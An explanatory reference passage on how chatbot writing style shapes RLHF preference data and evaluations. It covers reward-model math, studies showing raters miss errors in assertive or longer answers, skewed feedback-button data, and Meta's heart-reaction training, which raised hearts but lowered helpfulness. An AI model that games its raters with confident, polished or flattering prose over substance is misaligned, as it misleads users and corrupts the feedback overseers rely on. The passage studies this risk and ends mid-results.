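# How a chatbot's own writing style shapes the human feedback used to train and evaluate it

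## How a model's answers enter the feedback that trains it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. A model is first trained on a vast body of text, after which it can only continue whatever text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later phase, called post-training. For much of that phase they have no correct answers to train against, because nobody can write a formula for, say, a good reply to someone who is nervous about a speech. Instead, human raters compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

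Raters judge answers written by language models, often by the same model that is being trained. If raters like smooth, confident prose for its own sake, the next version writes more of it, and its ratings go up whether or not its answers have become more useful. Public chatbot rankings rely on similar judgments, so they can reward the same change in style. Measuring the quality of a model's conversation therefore requires knowing where in the process raters can mistake style for substance.

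### One answer's way through training

Suppose a user asks, "Can I freeze milk?" and the model writes two candidate answers. The first reads, "Yes. Leave room in the container, because milk expands. Thaw it in the fridge and shake it, since the fat separates." The second reads, "Great question! You absolutely can freeze milk. Just leave a little room in the container (milk expands!), thaw it in the fridge, and give it a good shake to bring the separated fat back together." A rater picks the second.

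*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, divides the classic recipe into three steps. Developers first fine-tune the raw model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect choices like the one about milk and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that established this recipe, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

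Raters' judgments lose detail before they reach the reward model. In some early work at Anthropic, raters marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a win or loss to train the reward model, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*. A slight preference for a friendlier answer then counts as much as a firm rejection of a dangerous one.

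The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number, the reward $r$. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns pairwise wins and losses into scores. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

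If the friendly answer has a score of 1.2 and the plain one 0.2, the formula gives the friendly answer a 73% chance of winning. The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%. Training lowers the loss, $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the friendly answer. If the rater picks the plain one, the loss is 1.31 and training makes a larger correction to the scores.

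In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. No person needs to read these answers. Whatever the reward model learned to favor from the milk comparison, whether accuracy, brackets or exclamation marks, now affects its scores for answers on unrelated topics, such as tax law or grief.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model without a reward model, by raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Its loss keeps the Bradley–Terry form but replaces the reward with changes in the model's own probabilities, so the raters' tastes still influence the model.

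### Where style gets in

Style enters this process in four ways. The most basic is that raters see only what a model writes. Developers prefer to collect judgements on answers from the current model or its close relatives ("on-policy" data), because models differ in their habits and the feedback should fit those of the model being trained. Lambert cites research that found such data particularly important for effective RLHF. But it narrows the range of styles raters can choose between. If both milk answers had opened with "Great question!", no vote could have counted against the opening, and its contribution would have cancelled out in the Bradley–Terry formula. The winning answer may also be bad in absolute terms, since raters can only choose the better of the answers they are shown. In longer exchanges, the conversation normally continues from the chosen answer, so its style can also influence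 what the rater sees next.

Response selection is this reference's term for the process that determines which answers receive any feedback. A paid annotator marks every pair in a queue, while a user of a live product can choose whether to press a thumbs-up button. If lively answers prompt more presses than equally good flat ones, they will be overrepresented in the data even when each press is a fair judgement.

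A polished style can also affect raters' judgement. Lambert lists an answer's length, formatting and opening words among rater biases, and controlled experiments can measure how strongly they sway people.

Finally, exposure may change what raters like. People who read chatbot prose every day could come to expect its cadence and mark down anything else, or they could grow tired of it. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling, while the utility theory used to justify reducing them to one score assumes that they stay fixed. A drift towards chatbot style is therefore plausible, but showing that it has happened would require measuring the same people's tastes over time.

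### A biased rater and a feedback loop

A fixed rater bias differs from a feedback loop, though people often confuse them. A fixed rater bias is a constant preference in raters' judgements, such as a preference for bulleted lists. A feedback loop also requires the model's output to change the data for the next round.

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs that GPT-4 rated. A model trained on it picks up whatever tastes GPT-4 had, but its own answers never enter the dataset, and the next developer downloads the same pairs. By contrast, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes six rounds of post-training for Meta's Llama 3, in which the best models from one round seeded the next. There is a loop if replacing the first-round model with one that has a different style would change the second round's data.

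A model can develop a strong stylistic habit even if raters only slightly preferred the style. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of the spread of contrastive phrases in research writing, argues that preference training can have this effect. A simple calculation shows how it could happen in a single round. RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from the starting model, with a weight $\beta$ on the penalty. At the exact optimum, the odds of one answer against another grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their rewards. Suppose raters prefer the polished version of an equally good answer 55 times in 100, a preference weak enough that many of them would not notice it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is then $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that used to write the two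 versions equally often would now write the polished one about 88 times in 100. Real training runs stop short of the optimum and reward models are noisy, so this figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how a particular model will behave.

A feedback loop also doesn't have to make the problem worse each round. Once all the candidate answers are polished, polish no longer decides which one raters prefer, and that source of pressure fades. But the data then no longer includes plain answers, so raters who would have preferred one can't choose it. Whether the drift stops, reverses or continues depends on what else enters the data each round and how much the raters change.

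### Telling wording from content

In this reference, surface fluency means the features of wording and presentation, such as rhythm, tone, length and formatting, that can change while the information stays the same. Content quality means how correct, relevant, complete and useful an answer is apart from its wording. The two milk answers differ in surface fluency. Both tell the user that freezing works, that the container needs spare room and why, where to thaw the milk, and what to do about the fat. Changing "thaw it in the fridge" to "thaw it on the counter" would change the content but barely affect the rhythm.

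Few real comparisons are so tidy. Lambert gives an example of a ranking task in which one answer is just "Paris." and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer one, perhaps because the extra facts were useful, or perhaps because it looked more like an answer. The record includes the preference but not the reason. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* has the same problem with its contrastive phrases, because ordinary preference data compare answers that differ in many ways at once and so cannot isolate the effect of one clause.

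A deeper objection is that style conveys some of an answer's information. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, considers style and information intertwined and thinks that the phrase "just style transfer" has held back understanding of RLHF. The textbook gives a good example, in which a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the reaction normal and suggests one quick run-through, choosing one or two points to get across, and then rest. For a frightened person, the tone is part of the help. Hedges raise a similar problem. "This will work" reads more smoothly than "this will probably work", but dropping "probably" removes information about how sure to be.

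Style and content are not fully separate even in an example meant to show the difference between them. Lambert prints two answers to a question about RLHF from Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, one from before preference training and one from after. Lambert describes the later answer as having similar information with more structure, formatting and length. That is broadly right, but the later answer also introduces inverse reinforcement learning, a technique missing from the earlier one, so a rater who preferred it could have been rewarding completeness.

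The distinction between style and content can still be used for measurement, but someone has to decide, for each task, which differences leave the information intact, and two careful people may decide differently. A measure that treats all warmth or all length as contamination will give lower scores to some answers that are better for their readers.

### Why conversation is more exposed than mathematics or code

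When a model solves a math problem or writes a program, developers can compare the final number with a known solution or run the code against tests. Using the result as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers can also build preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. Some writing tasks can be partly checked this way. One example in *Preference Data* asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but not whether the poem is good.

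In these cases, a well-written wrong answer gets no reward, but in conversation raters may well prefer it. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when judging which tone is kinder or which explanation is clearer. Wording matters most in these judgements. Conversation also contains plenty of facts that somebody could check, but a rater comparing two answers about a mortgage or a rash may lack the time or knowledge to check them, and can easily see how sure each answer sounds.

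Developers can compare a model's preference scores with its results on tasks that have checkable answers. In a note that Lambert quotes, Alibaba's Qwen team found that DPO improved its model's results in human preference evaluation but worsened them on benchmarks. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, passed over the checkpoints that scored best on chat tests graded by a language model and chose one that was stronger in mathematics, coding and reasoning. A team that cares only about conversation can't make this comparison unless it builds a second measure itself.

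This protection also has gaps even where answers can be checked. A test of the final number does not check the explanation around it, and reasoning models are usually trained on human preferences at some stage as well. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training, for example, combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Since late 2024 developers have tried to extend checking to open-ended requests through rubrics, lists of prompt-specific criteria that a language model applies to each answer. One rubric in Lambert, for a request to suggest exhibits for a museum, requires exactly five artefacts, which is easy to verify. It also requires "engaging language that stimulates curiosity", which rewards surface fluency directly.

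### How much developers still rely on human preferences

Published training recipes no longer center on human choices. Lambert and Timbers trace the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline in 2022 to DeepSeek R1 in 2025, which was built around large-scale training on verifiable rewards. In 2026, by their account, several developers began to train separate specialist models, for instance in mathematics or coding, and then train one general model to match the specialists' output token by token. Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each used more than ten specialists. Other 2026 models, such as Kimi K2.5, were released with no mention of this merging step.

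Lambert describes the preference stage as largely concerned with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify, so it may shape how a model sounds even when other stages use most of the computing. Training a model to match a specialist model token by token can also pass on the specialist's phrasing without any new rater choosing it.

Company documents confirm that developers still use human choices but reveal little about how many. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings, and that OpenAI and its vendors create further data. It also lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5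 and GPT-5.6, so older models' writing can also reach a newer model this way, whether or not a rater judges it first. The summary gives no figure for human preferences.

Such summaries exist because of European rules, which also explain their limited detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template requires providers to disclose whether they trained on data from user interactions. A yes can cover users' typed questions, their thumbs-up presses or both. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similarly broad statements from Google, for Gemini 3 Pro, and from Mistral. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports a general tendency towards unclear language in the published summaries.

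Researchers outside the companies can only make informed estimates of how much training relies on human feedback. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that most providers depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about it. Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Arena, the public site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies. That shows strong demand for human votes in evaluation, but not how many of those votes are used in training.

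Cost is a reason to use AI judges instead of human raters. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human judgement costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but more biased. This is a problem for style because random disagreement among people tends to average out as the data grow, but an AI judge's consistent bias does not. Studies that Lambert cites found that language models prefer their own answers to those of other models. A developer who replaced human raters with such a judge would therefore still have a feedback loop, but it would be shaped by a model's preferences instead of people's.

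## What polished writing does to a rater's judgement

The friendlier milk answer may win a comparison partly because it is pleasant to read. Psychologists call the ease of reading or hearing something "processing fluency". A sentence can feel easy because the reader already knows it is true, or because it is simple or rhymes. People are poor at telling these causes apart, so they may take the ease as a sign that the sentence is true.

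### Rhyme and perceived truth

Proverbs are a convenient way to test how polish affects judgement, because changing one word can break the rhyme and leave the advice intact. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 rhyming sayings that none of their pilot readers recognised, such as "Woes unite foes". They swapped one word for a synonym to get "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read ten sayings that rhymed and twenty that did not, and rated from 1 to 9 how accurately each described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two altered versions 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions about equally easy to understand, so the rhyming versions were not rated higher because their meaning was clearer. All 60 students said no when asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate in general.

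A gap of more than a point is large for such a small change, but part of it may be a penalty for odd wording. Some of the altered sayings are clumsy, such as "Great spenders are bad loaners", which ends on a word that hardly anyone uses. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), a follow-up by the same researchers, found the advantage again, but it shrank when participants were warned to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. A similar warning in raters' instructions may help.

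Chatbots often use balanced phrases. *Expressions such as “all for one, one for all”* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2022) reports four studies of sentences that repeat their key words in reverse order, such as "It's nice to be important, but it's more important to be nice". In the first study, 200 people judged these sentences slightly more accurate than paraphrases that broke the pattern ("more critical to be kind"). A second study, with 206 people, did not replicate the result. A third study did find the advantage, but its paraphrases rewrote a whole half of each sentence, which changes much more than the rhythm. A fourth study, with 186 students, also found it, and the students' faster responses to the patterned sentences explained part of the effect.

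Fluency may be only part of the mechanism. In *Rhyme as reason*, Blohm, Dera and Willems tracked the eye movements of 54 people reading 48 Dutch couplets. Readers found the rhyming versions more meaningful but did not generally read them faster. Differences in reading time on the rhyming words explained some, but not most, of the gain in perceived meaning.

A related finding, that concrete wording makes trivia seem truer, has replicated poorly. It came from a 2010 experiment with 46 people, which reported an effect of 0.48 standard deviations. One of its pairs compared "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" with "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false.) Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment in 2019 with about five times as many people. They found effects of 0.08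 in person and 0.11 online, and could not rule out zero for either. They did not test rhyme, but their result is a good reason not to assume that every small change of wording affects what people believe.

### Fluent and halting lecturers

A lecture audience is in a similar position to a chatbot's user, since both have to judge a source that seems more expert than they are. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to speak to medical educators about mathematical game theory, and introduced him as "Dr Myron L. Fox". His talk mixed contradictions, invented words and irrelevant jokes, but he delivered it with warmth and authority. Most of the 55 people who saw it, live or on video, rated it favourably. The "Dr Fox" study became famous, but it had no comparison lecture, so we can't tell how much the delivery added to the ratings.

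Later experiments filled that gap with filmed lectures that varied in both delivery and content. Philip Abrami and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 1982 and concluded that an expressive delivery raised students' ratings a lot but their test scores only a little. The amount of content had a large effect on test scores and a small one on ratings.

Shana Carpenter and colleagues tested fluency more directly in 2013, with a video of about a minute on the genetics of calico cats. In one version the speaker stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly. In the other, the same speaker hunched over notes and read haltingly. People who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but remembered about the same amount. The result only partly held when the researchers tested a 22-minute lecture in 2016. Students again rated the fluent instructor higher, and their test scores did not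 consistently differ, but overall they were no more confident of having learned the material. The effect on ratings, which developers collect, is therefore more consistent than the effect on confidence.

### Confident answers and the errors raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes in AI answers. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that set the tone. One instruction asked for an authoritative, persuasive answer and another for a cautious, uncertain one. Paid raters then marked factual errors, with guidance to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as factually wrong were:

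| Tone of the answers | Paid raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The paid raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The raters' figure was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a tenth for assertive ones.

The figures in the researchers' column are less reliable than they look. The researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error, spread over five writing styles, so each percentage is based on 60 answers at most. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between raters and researchers, which grew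 from about 5 points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones. Complex vocabulary, which the researchers also varied, made no significant difference to how many factual errors the raters reported.

An error affects a rater's score only if the rater both notices it and cares about it. In another experiment in the same paper, one group scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked, while another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less.

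Asking raters to judge accuracy separately did not fully stop other qualities of an answer from affecting that judgement. When Hosking and colleagues paired a question with an answer to a different one, raters correctly marked the answer as irrelevant. But they also marked it as less factual, even though its facts had not changed. They seem to have let a general impression of the answer affect their individual ratings.

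Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people scored it. Good answers may come across as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores. At a given quality score, raters found Meta's Llama 2, which had been through RLHF on its own answers, more assertive than Cohere's Command models. The researchers treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, because the models differed in other ways too.

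### Wrong answers against short ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, made raters choose between wrong answers and dull ones, which Hosking's experiments had not done. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and planting factual, spelling or grammatical mistakes, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. The factual mistakes could be glaring; one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

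Two groups, 377 paid crowd workers and 20 "experts", compared the answers in pairs. "Expert" here means someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not a specialist in the subject of the questions. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo works like the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one in favour of the higher-rated answer.

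| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes but correct facts, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Crowd raters scored long answers full of major errors 55 Elo points above short correct ones, which implies that the long answer would win about 58% of the time. Experts preferred the short correct answers, and their ratings imply that the short answer would win about 69% of the time.

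The crowd's ratings look more like those of people who were not reading closely than those of people who loved polish. The ratings were bunched together, and even at equal length the crowd would have preferred the correct answer to the badly wrong one only about 59% of the time, against 83% for the experts. Length was one of the few things that still seemed to affect the crowd's ratings, but the short answers had room for less information, so a preference for longer ones is not purely a matter of style. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise than four-digit numbers suggest.

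Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's performance as a judge, but a separate accuracy rating doesn't help much if raters don't check the answers. The crowd still rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones (955 against 963).

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

People can also trust an answer more without getting better at telling whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a full explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a brief one, and some with just a line such as "I am sure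 that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

Full explanations made people more confident than brief ones, and brief ones made them more confident than a line about certainty alone. The Bayes factor for full versus brief explanations was 25, meaning that the data fitted a difference 25 times better than no difference. To test whether the extra text helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a person gave more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.54 with full explanations and 0.57 with only the line about certainty. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no real difference.

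Expressions of certainty affected people's confidence even more clearly. They mislead people when a model sounds confident about everything, but they can help when they reflect how confident the model is internally. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In that selection, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

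### Tests on newer models

The models in these experiments are long out of date, so their error rates don't describe current models. But the raters were people, and there is less reason to think that people's reading habits have changed as quickly.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran by far the largest of the recent tests, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On scales from 0 to 100, the raters found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and thought their writers 7.8 points more confident. All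 three models had broadly similar effects.

Like the readers, the writers usually preferred the AI version. They chose it in 63% of cases, even after writing their own, and edited it only 23% of the time. In a further experiment with 669 writers, some saw warnings that AI tends to make writing clearer, or to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on which version they preferred, whereas a caution did help in the proverb experiment. One possible reason is that the proverb readers learned what to disregard in their judgement, while these writers learned only what AI tends to do and could still like those effects.

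Confidence can't be the only thing that appeals to readers. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) gave 99 people pairs of fact-checks of the same false claim, one by a professional fact-checker and the other by GPT-4, Llama 2 or Mistral. The two were similar in length, and readers didn't know AI was involved. About 62% preferred the AI articles for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. Yet the AI articles expressed less certainty than the professional ones, according to an automated measure of the full collection from which the pairs came. Readers instead praised the AI articles' structure and neutral tone.

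### How much of this is about rhythm

Only the research on proverbs and mirrored sentences comes close to isolating the effect of cadence, and the results for mirrored sentences were mixed. In both cases, people judged single sentences about life in general, often with no way to check them. A chatbot answer may run to several paragraphs and contain claims that a rater could look up. Neither line of research settles whether a pleasing rhythm would have more influence in a longer answer, because it keeps recurring, or less, because the rater has more information to judge by and starts to notice the pattern.

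The experiments on AI answers mainly test features other than polish. Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness, but their instructions also changed how often models refused and how much they wrote. Wu and Aji varied length, as did Steyvers and colleagues, but longer answers usually contain more information. The fact-checks in Zhou's experiment were matched for length, which rules out length as an explanation, but they differed in author and content, so many other explanations remain.

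Röttger and colleagues offer a hint about how much wording alone might contribute. When the AI received only a number showing how strongly the writer agreed with a proposal, and had to come up with all the reasons itself, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 rating scales. When it was told to rewrite the writer's full paragraph, the average shift was 4.8 points. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from what the AI adds. Even the smaller shift may partly reflect added content, and it covers every kind of change in wording, from vocabulary to sentence structure, so these experiments can't show that a chatbot's high ratings come from its cadence.

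### Expert readers and recognisable AI prose

Some readers dislike the way chatbots write. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading creative-writing programmes and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write short passages in the style of well-known authors. Two groups, 28 readers with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated members of the public, then compared the passages blind.

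The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where anything below 1 favours the human. The general readers leaned towards the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.82. These ratios make the preferences look more extreme than they were. Elsewhere in the study, a ratio of 1.87 corresponds to a 58% chance of choosing the AI passage. By the same conversion, general readers chose the AI about 57% of the time and trained readers about 27%.

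The trained readers preferred the AI passages once the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, choosing them for quality 58% of the time. General readers chose them 70% of the time. An AI-detection program flagged only 3% of these passages, compared with 97% of the earlier AI passages. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like the detector rated a passage, the less the trained readers liked it, and measurable habits such as a high density of clichés explained about 16% of that penalty. The general readers did not mark down machine-like passages in the same way.

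This suggests that readers don't always prefer smooth AI prose. A developer who collects votes from the public could push a model towards habits that trained readers strongly dislike, while one who hires novelists might train those habits out. The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the trained readers scored 0.41 on the quality of the original passages and the general readers scored 0.08. A preference from the general group is therefore an average over people who agree only slightly more than chance.

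Even subject experts can like AI-polished writing. In a pilot study for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 specialists in language technology compared passages from research papers in their own field with versions that GPT-3.5 had "improved". Overall, they found the AI versions clearer and more exciting, but they expressed negative attitudes towards language models in their comments. People's stated views on AI writing may therefore be a poor guide to which passage they will pick. The kind of expert a developer hires also matters, because being good at spotting clichés doesn't help a novelist notice a wrong drug dose.

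### When readers know who wrote it

Most of the readers who compared human and AI writing in these experiments did not know which was which, and labels can change people's choices. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one story in 99 styles. They asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% when swapped labels attributed GPT-4's text to Queneau.

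The passages were the same under correct and swapped labels, so the 13.7-point difference came from what people believed about the author. That difference is larger than the AI's lead in the blind comparison, and labelling the passages correctly could reverse the apparent winner. However, the task was to match a literary style, and labels might matter less for a practical answer, such as one about freezing milk.

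Thirteen AI models did the same task, and the authorship labels affected them far more than they affected people. The models chose the AI version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. Using an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers in place of a person, would therefore make this problem worse if its input showed who wrote each answer.

In ordinary preference data, both answers usually come from AI, so a prejudice against machines would count against each. The prejudice becomes a problem when developers mix in human-written answers, for instance to test whether a model matches a professional. Developers can remove labels showing who wrote each answer, but that may not be enough with readers like Chakrabarty's creative-writing graduates, who could recognise a chatbot by its clichés.

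## Feedback buttons in live products: who responds and what training on it does

ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Meta's chatbot lets people attach a heart to a message. Unlike paid raters, users can ignore these buttons, and they nearly always do. A writing style can therefore raise a model's measured approval just by making people who already liked its answers more likely to give feedback.

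### How approval can rise while quality stays the same

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations and satisfies the user in 80% of them. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer sees an approval rate of 44%. The developer then releases a version that ends its answers more warmly. It satisfies just as many people, but satisfied users become twice as likely to press thumbs-up, perhaps because a friendly goodbye invites a response, and the approval rate rises to 62%.

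| | Plain closings | Warmer closings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 160 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 100 |
| Approval | 44% | 62% |

Approval mixes up how many people are satisfied with how readily they click:

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{r_{+}}{r_{-}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of conversations that satisfy the user, $r_{+}$ is the share of satisfied users who press thumbs-up, and $r_{-}$ is the share of dissatisfied users who press thumbs-down. In the example, the ratio starts at 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and rises to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. A real improvement in quality, with $q$ rising from 80% to 89% at the original click rates, would also have raised the ratio to 1.6.

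A real improvement would have cut the thumbs-down count from 100 to about 56. Here it stays at 100, which suggests that the chatbot didn't really improve. But if the warmer style also makes unhappy users less likely to complain, the count could fall without any real improvement.

Training on these clicks would reproduce the distortion. If the developer pooled the rated conversations from both versions and trained a reward model to predict which got a thumbs-up, the reward for warm closings would be higher by $\ln(1.6/0.8)$, or about 0.69. That is more than three times the gap from a 55% preference in the earlier calculation, even though nobody in this example prefers the warm answers.

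### Who presses the buttons

The click rates in the example are hypothetical, but real ones are also low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Because so few users respond, small changes in who responds can matter a lot, and the mix may change as models improve. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of such conversations rose over the year. Claude or its users may have changed, but the researchers also suggest that as a model makes fewer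 basic mistakes, fewer people click to complain about them, so emotional conversations make up more of the rated sample. A developer who compares this year's approval rate with last year's may therefore be comparing different kinds of conversation.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually detailed test by Meta of training on such a signal. The test used the hearts that people left on messages from Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. About one message in a thousand received a heart. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

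The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher in a user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that getting more hearts would make people stay, since someone who enjoys the chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back.

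Han and colleagues then trained a reward model, called P[Love], to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so the model had enough to learn from. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, even if its reader had never thought of reacting.

P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts in the live product. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers thought it would likely be useful only for improving tone or style.

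They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of P[Love]. In all three, the helpfulness reward model had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward model had a weight of 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned each live user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
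| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to 1,100 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from less than 1% to about 19%. This interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many. The aggressive version's gain is much harder to explain by chance.

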